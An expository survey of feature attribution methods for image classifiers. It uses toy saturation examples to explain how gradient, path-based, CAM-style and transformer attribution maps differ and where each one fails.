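# How well feature attribution methods identify the image regions that drive a vision model's output

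## What an attribution map says and what would make it right

A feature attribution method assigns each pixel or region of an image a number meant to measure how much it mattered to a vision model's output. These numbers form an attribution map, which researchers usually show as a coloured overlay on the image. Many call it a saliency map or heat map. A doctor might want one to see which part of an MRI scan led a model to report a tumour, and an engineer might want one to find out why a model mistook a husky for another breed.

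Most of the literature concerns image classifiers. An image classifier is a function, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each class in a fixed list ("husky", "goldfinch", "wash basin"). That number is the class score, and it comes in two forms. The raw form, the logit, can be any size, positive or negative. A function named softmax then turns the logits y into probabilities p that add up to 1:

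p_c = exp(y_c) / Σ_k exp(y_k)

Softmax keeps the order of the classes, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and either score leads to the same decision. But the two scores can rise for different reasons, because a class's probability can also go up when the logits of the other classes go down. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they generated images that maximise the score of a class.

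Attribution methods rely on two further ideas, the gradient and the baseline. The gradient is the rate at which the class score changes when each pixel changes by a tiny amount, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. The baseline is a reference image, often black or blurred, that represents the absence of information. It is needed because a claim such as "this region added 0.3 to the score" only makes sense relative to something else. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They chose an all-black image for handwritten digits because the background of those images is black, but the choice is harder for a photograph of a black dog, where black is part of the subject.

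### Three things "drives the output" can mean

Attribution is straightforward in a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The gradient for a pixel is its weight. The pixel's share of the score, relative to a baseline, is the weight times the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. Setting the pixel back to the baseline lowers the score by that same amount, regardless of the other pixels' values. The same weights therefore determine all three measures of importance.

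Neural networks are not linear, and a very small example is enough to pull the answers apart. It comes from Shrikumar and colleagues, who drew it as a toy network. Take an image with two regions, A and B, and let a and b be the strength of the evidence for "husky" in each. The class score is

F = min(1, a + b)

so evidence counts until it adds up to 1, and any more makes no difference. In the image at hand a = b = 1, and in the baseline both are 0. One can think of A as the dog's face and B as its coat, either of them enough on its own.

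In one sense, a region drives the output if the score is sensitive to small changes there. The gradient measures this sensitivity, and here it is zero for both regions because a + b is 2, well past the ceiling, so a small change to either strength leaves F at 1. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a recent textbook, describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". That description is wrong for this image because it implies that the network is looking at nothing, yet the score would be 0 without the two regions.

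An attribution can also mean a region's share of the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. The score is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, and the two regions affect it identically, so an equal split gives each 0.5. The shares sum to the difference in score, a property known as completeness. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path of images from the baseline to the input, also gives each region 0.5, because the score climbs as both strengths rise together from 0 to 0.5 and stays flat from there.

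Completeness does not require the equal split, though. Restoring A first and B second gives A the whole 1 and B nothing, which also sums to 1. The baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is a blurred version of the photograph that leaves each region at half strength, its score is already 1, so there is no increase to attribute to either region.

The third meaning is that the score changes if someone removes or replaces the region. Removing A alone gives min(1, 0 + 1), so the score stays at 1, and the same goes for B. Removing both lowers it to 0. Replacing a region can have a different effect from removing it. If an editor paints over the face with something that counts against "husky", say with strength −1, the score falls from 1 to 0, even though deleting the face didn't change it. This difference matters to anyone who wants a counterfactual image, which is a realistic edited version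 of the input that stays close to the original but that the model classifies differently.

| Question about F = min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1 | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the score at the input | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the score, split equally, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in the score if this region alone goes | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in the score if both regions go | 1 (jointly) | 1 (jointly) |
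| Score if this region alone stays | 1 | 1 |

Every row is true of the same model and image. Shrikumar and colleagues present the zeros as a defect of methods that use gradients or alter one input at a time, because such methods "fail to model saturation". That criticism is fair if a user reads a zero as "the model makes no use of this region", but the zeros are correct answers to the questions in their own rows. *Null importance* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, between the effect of leaving one feature out of the full model and that feature's average contribution over all combinations of the others. In the toy example, the effect of leaving one feature out is 0 and its average contribution is 0.5.

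Removing a region from an image always means replacing its pixels with something else. A removal test replaces pixels in order of their attribution and measures how the model's score changes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement can change which attribution method performs best in this test. A photograph with a grey patch is also off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the model was trained on, so the score may change because of the patch itself.

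### The same pattern in real classifiers

The two-region case occurs in practice. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images, noticed during the development of a heat-map method, in which a small patch was enough for the network to recognise the object, yet removing that patch did not lower the network's confidence.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for such cases systematically. They divided each of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. Then they looked for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original probability when the rest of the image was blanked or heavily blurred. The classifier was VGG, which was already old at the time. For about 80% of the images, 10 patches or fewer were enough, roughly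 a fifth of the picture. Some images had two or more such sets with no patch in common, as in the face-or-coat case. It is unclear how many did, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. One breakdown of its widest search puts the share at about 18% of images, but the reported average for that search, 1.87 sets per image, would require a far larger share. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, tested three models on three datasets and also found that classifiers often accept more than one explanation for the same label.

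*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines a sufficient set as a minimal set of pixels that yields the original class when everything else is masked, and a necessary set as a minimal set whose masking changes the class. If the toy classifier outputs "husky" whenever F reaches 1, its sufficient sets are {A} and {B}, and its only necessary set is {A, B}. In a real network, adding pixels to a sufficient set can change the class. In one of the paper's examples, a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet50, a widely used classifier, to output "ladybug". Adding no more than 20 pixels from the same photograph changed the output to a young newt, although ResNet50 classified the full photograph as a ladybug.

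Their examples also show that part of an image can be enough to preserve the predicted class without preserving its score. ResNet50 classified a photograph of a wash basin correctly with a confidence of 0.6. It assigned the same class to a very small part of the photograph with a confidence of 0.04, but recovering the original 0.6 took 82% of the image. A claim about what drives the output therefore also needs to specify whether the output is the class or the score, since the pixels that determine the class can be a small fraction of those that determine the score.

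These cases point to a limit that all attribution methods share. A grid of 49 patches has about 563 trillion subsets, each with its own score, but an attribution map has only 49 numbers. The toy model's rule is "A or B", and a reader who doesn't already know that can't infer it from one number for A and one for B.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse when judging an attribution map. Faithfulness is how well the map matches what the model uses, while plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects the model to use. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, a map that highlights the dog is plausible but unfaithful. Many viewers would take the faithful map, which highlights the snow, for a malfunction.

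Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge by eye whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They wrote about language models, but the argument also applies to images. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct maps to compare others against. Hand-drawn outlines of the object cannot serve as that set, because they show where the object is, and the classifier may use something else. This is most obvious when the classifier is wrong, which is often when someone wants the map.

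Attribution maps can also help people work better without showing what drove the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

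Even complete knowledge of a model may not determine a single correct map. The model in the two-region example is one short formula, yet several maps of it are defensible. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They argue that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on which formal properties the user prefers.

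That seems right about shares of credit, which depend on the choice of a baseline and a rule for dividing the credit, but it is too strong when the user has already fixed the question. An engineer who wants to know how a particular blur over the face changes the husky logit can run the classifier on the blurred image. The error of a map meant to predict this effect can then be measured. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and every method would eventually fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

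### Why this class, and why this class rather than that one

What an attribution map should show depends partly on what the user wants explained. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2026) distinguishes "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from the broader "why dog?". It argues that researchers have never agreed on which of these questions a saliency map should answer.

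In the toy model, an equal split makes the face half of the answer to "why husky?" but no part of the answer to "why husky rather than shih-tzu?" Suppose F is the husky logit and a rival class, shih-tzu, has logit G = 0.5a, so that the face counts for both breeds and the coat for husky alone. At the input, F is 1 and G is 0.5, so husky leads by 0.5. The equal split gives the face 0.5 of F and all 0.5 of G, which cancel when G is subtracted from F, so the coat gets the whole lead. Removing the face leaves F at 1 but lowers G to 0, which doubles the lead.

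Which question a method answers can depend on a detail that users easily overlook, namely whether the software starts from the logit or from the probability. The gradient of the probability of class t is proportional to

∇y_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∇y_s

where ∇y_s is the gradient of the logit of class s, and α_s is the softmax weight of that class once class t is left out. In words, it is the map for the target class minus a weighted average of the maps for its rivals, with the strongest rivals counting most. The probability thus gives a contrastive map, and the logit does not.

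Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) measured the difference in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeating the 2022 experiments behind this result with their own code. They tuned a VGG network to tell bird species apart and selected photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. On average, this runner-up had 0.288 of the top two species' combined probability. They then kept only the parts of each image that counted in the runner-up's favour according to Grad-CAM, a method that builds coarse maps from a late layer of the network, and blurred the rest. The runner-up's share rose to 0.461 with maps computed from the logit and to 0.759 with maps computed from the probability. The logit maps for the two species also looked much alike, which suggests that they mostly marked features that any bird of that general kind has. Someone who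 wants to edit an image so that the classifier switches from one class to another is asking the contrastive question, and a map of the logit alone may lead them to edit the wrong regions.

### How researchers rate these methods today

Because the purpose of the maps is unsettled, so is how to evaluate them. *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, a 2023 tutorial for newcomers by Gomez and Mouchère, lists both what exactly the maps are good for and how to evaluate them among the field's open questions.

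Interpretability researchers are currently lukewarm about attribution methods. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. For safety-relevant work, they rate the methods as helpful for "triage, debugging, and initial auditing", but insufficient on their own for explaining the internal computation. Their main criticism is that a map of influential pixels doesn't show what the network does with those pixels. That is true, but it leaves open the more modest question of whether the map marks the right pixels. This matters even for triage, since a map that marks the wrong region leads the engineer to fix the wrong thing.

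## Maps computed from the gradient

The attribution maps that require the least computation take one forward and one backward pass through the network. The forward pass computes the class score from the image. The backward pass calculates how strongly each intermediate value affects that score, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues carried the reasoning for linear models over to deep networks, because close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates the class score:

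S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The method takes an image and a class c, and computes the gradient w of the class's logit S_c with respect to the image's pixel values. For a colour photograph, w has three entries per pixel (red, green and blue), and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of their absolute values. The output is a map of non-negative numbers at the same resolution as the image.

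Taking the absolute value discards the sign, and whether that helps depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, while the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. In photographs, a ball's gradient can be negative when the ball is darker than its background and positive when it is brighter, though the ball matters equally in both cases. They also found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest. Unless the software caps these outliers, the map can be almost entirely black.

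The linear approximation only holds near I₀, and the method fails when the interesting change in the score lies further away. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z) is max(0, z), a function that many image networks apply between layers. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input. When x is below 1, ReLU(1 − x) equals 1 − x, so f(x) = x and the slope is 1. When x is above 1, the ReLU outputs 0, so f(x) = 1 and the slope is 0. The score therefore rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, yet the gradient at the input is 0. Since f(x) equals min(1, x), this is the husky example again, with x as the total evidence a + b.

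Sundararajan and colleagues say the zero attribution violates an axiom, because only x changed and the score changed with it. They add that in real networks this problem makes gradient maps highlight irrelevant features.

### Gradient times input

A simple modification multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value:

φ_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

The result is signed, and in a linear model it equals the pixel's contribution to the score relative to an image of all zeros. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the method therefore has a baseline that the user doesn't choose. The method doesn't solve the saturation problem, since it gives 2 × 0 = 0 in the example above.

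The hidden baseline also creates blind spots, because a pixel with the value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. If 0 encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, as Smilkov and colleagues note. The affected colour depends on how the software prepares the image. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred on zero, so pixels of average colour get an attribution of 0. Multiplying by the input also makes maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness comes from the photograph, because an edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

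A change in the input too small to see can also cause a large jump in the map. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this defect with a single unit that outputs ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, both the output and the attribution to x are 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01 but the attribution to x is 10.01. The constant −10 inside the unit accounts for the difference.

### Why gradients look noisy, and SmoothGrad

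A gradient map of a photograph often looks like static with a faint outline of the object. One possible reason is that the network does depend on pixels scattered across the image. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but favour the explanation that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical.

To test this, they moved one image in small steps towards a slightly noisier copy that looked the same to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel changed considerably, even as a fraction of the largest gradient in the image.

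A score's gradient can fluctuate sharply even when the score itself is nearly a straight line. For example, the made-up score S(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, so it is practically a straight line with slope 1. Its gradient, however, is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. Training mostly optimizes a network for correct scores and does little to directly constrain the slope between one image and the next. Networks built from ReLUs also consist of linear pieces joined at creases, and the gradient jumps at each crease.

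Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, also attribute the "white noise" look to shattered gradients, which barely resemble each other at neighbouring inputs. They say the noise prevents pixel-level maps from being class-specific in practice.

SmoothGrad averages out the fluctuations. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map M_c for each copy and takes the mean:

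M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

In the made-up example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 brings the average gradient to almost exactly 1. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by eye and also compared their method with others by eye, on 200 images, so the comparison is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. They also found that adding noise during training made the gradient maps cleaner, which better supports their explanation that an uneven score function makes the maps noisy. They still call this explanation a conjecture, because the added noise might affect some textures more than others.

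Sarpong and Commey explain that if the gradients keep their signs, SmoothGrad computes the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at x is the original model's average score over noisy copies of x. The resulting map therefore describes a slightly different classifier from the one in use. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

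SmoothGrad does not solve saturation either, unless the noise is large enough to reach the sloping part of the function. In the example with input 2, a noisy copy has a non-zero gradient only if it falls below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.4, which is 20% of the range from 0 to 2, about 0.6% of copies do, so SmoothGrad gives x an attribution of about 0.006.

The noise can also push pixels outside the range of valid values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add noise to the map, and reports that they make up as much as 12.62% of samples. The original method is still used. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, averaged over 50 copies with 10% noise to clean up maps of which parts of a training image influenced a later prediction.

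### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides methods for reducing noise in gradients into those that add noise and those that change backpropagation, the procedure that passes the signal from the score back to the pixels. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change how that signal passes through each ReLU.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced deconvolution to show what kind of input excites a given part of the network. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it is nearly the same calculation as the gradient. The gradient blocks the backward signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass, while deconvolution blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative, regardless of the forward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014)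 proposed guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal in both cases.

| ReLU's input on the forward pass | Signal arriving on the way back | Gradient passes on | Deconvolution passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation take the same inputs as the gradient and return a map at full resolution. Guided backpropagation produces especially crisp maps. Max-pooling is a step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Deconvolution, unlike guided backpropagation, relies on a record of where those values were, so it worked poorly in networks without max-pooling.

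Both methods produce crisp maps, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither computes a true gradient. Discarding negative signals can remove real evidence. In the saturation example, an input of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5 and a true gradient of 1, so nothing has saturated. Increasing x raises the score by lowering the output of the ReLU, which the formula subtracts, so the signal that reaches the ReLU on the backward pass is −1. Both methods block this signal and give x an attribution of 0.

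In photographs, the most visible problem is that the maps don't distinguish well between classes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show that, for a picture of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produces almost the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Later tests found that randomising the network's weights also changes guided backpropagation maps little.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

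DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, uses the full change from a baseline, where the gradient uses tiny changes. It runs both the image and the baseline through the network and records the difference Δ in each unit's value. It then divides the change in the score, Δt, into contributions C_i that satisfy completeness, Σ_i C_i = Δt. Each connection gets a multiplier, which is its contribution divided by the change in its input. In a linear layer the multiplier is the weight, and at a ReLU the Rescale rule sets it to Δoutput/Δinput. DeepLIFT combines the multipliers backward through the layers by multiplication and addition, as backpropagation does with slopes.

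In the saturation example, the ReLU's input, 1 − x, falls from 1 at the baseline to −1 at x = 2, and its output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore −1 / −2 = 0.5, whereas the gradient at x = 2 is 0. The minus signs before x and before the ReLU cancel, so the contribution of x is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the whole rise in the score. In the two-region version, the face and the coat get 0.5 each.

Rescale fails when a score depends on two inputs being present together. Suppose the score is min(a, b), with a = 3, b = 1 and a baseline of zero for both. If the network computes this as a − ReLU(a − b), Rescale assigns the full score of 1 to b and 0 to a, even though removing either input would reduce the score to 0. To handle such cases, Shrikumar and colleagues designed another rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.

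Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up a score layer by layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the class score as the "relevance" of the output unit. Each unit k then hands its relevance R_k down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed on the forward pass:

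R_{i←k} = R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

Here a_i is the output of unit i, and w_ik is the weight of its connection to k. A unit's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives, and the process repeats down to the pixels. The result is a map in which positive values count for the class and negative values count against it.

The formula becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with relevance 2 has inputs that contributed 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1 and the inputs receive 60 and −58. A common fix adds a constant ε to the absolute value of the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied LRP to tissue images with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and a different rule in the convolutional layers. With ε = 1, the inputs above receive about 5.5 and −5.3. These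 values are more reasonable, but they add up to about 0.2 instead of 2, so most of the relevance is lost.

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, mainly that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. They acknowledge that many different rules satisfy these constraints, so two people who both report "an LRP map" may have computed different maps.

The basic LRP rule above does not use a baseline to avoid saturation, although Sundararajan and colleagues group LRP with DeepLIFT as methods that do. Shrikumar and colleagues note that, apart from numerical safeguards, the original LRP rules are equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor. In the saturation example, the ReLU outputs 0 at x = 2, so it receives no relevance and passes none on to x.

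| Attribution to x for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | At x = 0.5, where f = 0.5 | At x = 2, where f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, standard deviation 0.4 | about 0.89 | about 0.006 |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

DeepLIFT is the only method in the table that accounts for the score in both columns. Its weakness is that its attributions can depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection to both DeepLIFT and LRP, but Sarpong and Commey list the standard versions of both as free of the problem.

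### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids the noise of pixel-level gradients by stopping the backward pass at a late layer. It applies to convolutional networks, in which each layer outputs a stack of small grids known as channels or feature maps. Each channel responds to some pattern, and each cell of its grid records how strongly that pattern appears in the corresponding part of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues expected the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise, because their channels respond to things like object parts but still keep track of location. The calculation goes as follows:

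1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps A^1, A^2, … of the chosen layer, along with the logit y_c of the class.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell (i, j) of every feature map, ∂y_c/∂A^k_ij.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each channel to get one weight per channel: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y_c/∂A^k_ij.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up and set negative cells to zero: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).
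5. Enlarge L to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells.

The averaging in step 3 comes from an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which only works for networks that average each final feature map into one number and then take a weighted sum of those numbers. In such a network one can reorder the sums:

S_c = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij = (1/Z) Σ_ij ( Σ_k w_k A^k_ij )

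Up to the constant 1/Z, the bracketed expression on the right equals what location (i, j) adds to the logit. The gradient is w_k/Z at every cell in channel k, so averaging it loses no information. Grad-CAM applies the same method to networks in which the gradient varies from cell to cell.

The ReLU in step 4 keeps only the locations that raise the score. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, the maps sometimes covered more than the target object. But the ReLU also removes evidence against the class, which would be useful to someone trying to raise that class's score by editing the image.

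Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they are computed from coarse feature maps. In VGG the last convolutional layer is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so for an image 224 pixels wide each cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Enlarging the map makes it look smooth but adds no detail. Each cell also depends on pixels well outside its own square, because many layers of convolution mix in the surroundings. Grad-CAM can therefore locate a cat, but, as Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. To recover details such as the stripes, they multiplied the map by a guided backpropagation map, but guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so the combined map has that problem too.

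### What the averaging hides

Draelos and Carin showed that step 3 can make Grad-CAM highlight places that the network did not use. Suppose a network's feature map has one channel and two locations, both with the value 2, and the logit is 2 × left + 0 × right. The network does not use the right-hand location. But the gradients are 2 and 0, which average to 1, so Grad-CAM gives each location 1 × 2 = 2 and the two look equally important.

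Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

L_ij = Σ_k (∂y_c/∂A^k_ij) · A^k_ij

In the example this gives 4 and 0, which is correct. The formula also gives a negative value to a location that counts against the class. If the right-hand weight were −1 instead of 0, HiResCAM would give that location −2, while Grad-CAM would give both locations the same positive value.

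Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is correct for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. In such a network, the logit is a weighted sum of all the cells plus a constant, so the gradient of each cell is its weight, and the products in HiResCAM are the terms that the network adds up. For networks with the averaging step that CAM requires, such as ResNet50, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map when applied to the last convolutional layer, but their maps can differ for other architectures. On natural images, Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM maps were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM maps, though HiResCAM sometimes showed that the network had also used parts of the scene that Grad-CAM left out.

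The word "guaranteed" in the HiResCAM abstract can obscure the limits of the proof. VGG falls outside the proof because it ends in three fully connected layers. In such a network, HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to a late layer, and it can fail through saturation in the same way. The guarantee also applies only to cells of the last feature map. The value of a cell that the final layer used may come from pixels some distance away, so the enlarged map can still highlight the wrong part of the photograph.

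Other researchers have changed the channel weights instead. Sarpong and Commey describe Score-CAM, which uses no gradients. It turns each channel into a mask, applies the mask to the image and uses the resulting class score as the channel's weight, which requires one forward pass per channel.

### Vision transformers and CLIP-type models

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps of this kind. It cuts the image into equal square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, a token. It then adds an extra token, the class token, from which the last layer computes the logits. In each block, a step named attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens:

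output = Σ_v s_v · (v W + b)

Here v runs over the tokens, W and b are learned, and the weights s_v are positive and add up to 1. A small network then processes each token separately.

The weights s_v measure how much of each patch's token goes into the class token. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, consider them partial and insufficient evidence for attribution. After the first block, the token in a patch's position already contains information from other patches, so a high weight on it does not mean that the network used that part of the image. The weights also leave out what each token contributes after passing through W, which may count for the class, against it or neither.

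Sarpong and Commey name two methods that have become standard for transformers. Attention rollout deals with the mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of successive blocks, after averaging each with the identity matrix to represent the part of a token that passes through unchanged:

rollout = Π_l (A^(l) + I)/2

It estimates how much of each patch reached the class token, but its formula doesn't include the class, so the maps for "husky" and "shih-tzu" are identical. The other method, transformer relevance propagation, extends LRP to attention. It starts from the score of a chosen class and passes relevance back through the attention steps and the feed-forward networks, keeping the total relevance the same at each layer.

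The plain gradient and SmoothGrad work on transformers without adaptation, because the logit is still a differentiable function of the pixels. For Grad-CAM, the patch tokens can be arranged in a grid and treated as feature maps. However, the classifier uses only the class token, so the gradient for the patch tokens that come out of the last block is zero, and Grad-CAM must use tokens from an earlier point in the network.

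Jeanneret and colleagues changed the network instead. In their Hindered Transformer, patches never exchange information with each other, and the class token only collects information from them. The logit is then a sum of one contribution per patch and block, and the map consists of the terms of that sum. Jeanneret and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as a reasonable trade-off. The network's constant terms don't come from any patch, so the method spreads them evenly over all patches. A patch's contribution to the sum is also not the amount by which the score would fall without it, because the attention weights add up to 1 and removing one patch changes the weights of the others. The method requires training a new network, so it cannot explain one that is already in use.

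CLIP-type models, named after OpenAI's 2021 model, replace the fixed list of classes with text. One network turns the image into a vector u, and another turns a caption such as "a photo of a husky" into a vector t. The score is their cosine similarity, u·t/(|u||t|). For a fixed caption, the score is a differentiable function of the pixels, so gradients and relevance rules can start from it as they would from a logit. The user defines the output by writing the caption, so two wordings of the same class can produce different maps. If the software compares several captions with a softmax and starts from the resulting probability, the map becomes contrastive and depends on which other captions the user supplied.

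## Maps computed along a path from a baseline image

The gradient at the input misses evidence whose effect on the score has already saturated. But if the score is higher at the input than at the baseline, it must have risen somewhere in between, where the gradient was not zero. Path methods therefore add up gradients along a series of images from the baseline to the input. The best known is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed to avoid saturation, as DeepLIFT does, but without depending on how the network implements its function.

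### Integrated gradients

The method fades the baseline x′ into the input x, with every pixel moving at a constant rate. The attribution of pixel i is the distance it moves times its average gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues used the probability of the highest-scoring class as F, but the formula also works with the logit.

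In the two-region example, both strengths equal α along this line, so the score is min(1, 2α). The gradient for the face is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, which averages to 0.5. The face's strength rises from 0 to 1, so its attribution is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the coat's is the same.

For a real network, the software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced images:

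IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i

Each term in the sum takes one gradient call. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 calls usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), and to take more steps if they don't. In the two-region example, five steps give each region 0.4, for a total of 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, each region gets 0.48, and the total of 0.96 is within 5% of 1.

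The check cannot detect errors that cancel. If one pixel's attribution is 5 too high and another's is 5 too low, the sum is still correct.

The straight line is only one possible path. For any path γ(α) from the baseline to the input, the attribution is

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂γ_i × dγ_i/dα dα

Every path gives the same total but divides it differently among the pixels. A path that restores the face before the coat assigns the whole total of 1 to the face. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and treats interchangeable pixels alike. However, in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) found an error in their uniqueness claims.

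The straight-line path can still divide credit oddly. For the score min(a, b) with a = 3 and b = 1, integrated gradients gives b all the credit because b is the smaller value at every point on the line. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gave the same result. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function and consider the choice between that result and an equal split somewhat subjective.

### The choice of baseline

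The factor (x_i − x′_i) gives an attribution of 0 to any pixel with the same value in the baseline and the input, however the network uses that pixel. Gradient times input has the same problem with pixels whose value is 0. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that, with a black baseline, the black feathers of a blackbird get no attribution even if the network uses them to recognise the bird. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows the same problem in a photograph of black jets, where the map gives the jets almost no attribution and marks artefacts outside their outlines.

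Sundararajan and colleagues set two conditions for a baseline. Its score should be near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the input's score, and it should contain no signal. The second condition is needed because an image of something else can also score zero. For example, imperceptible changes to a photograph of a microscope can bring its "elephant" score to zero, but a map that uses the altered photograph as its baseline would partly reflect the microscope and those changes.

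No common baseline is free of drawbacks:

| Baseline | Pixels that get little or no credit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black ones | Hides dark objects |
| White | White ones | Hides light objects |
| Blurred copy of the input | Those in smooth areas, which blurring barely changes | The class may still be recognisable |
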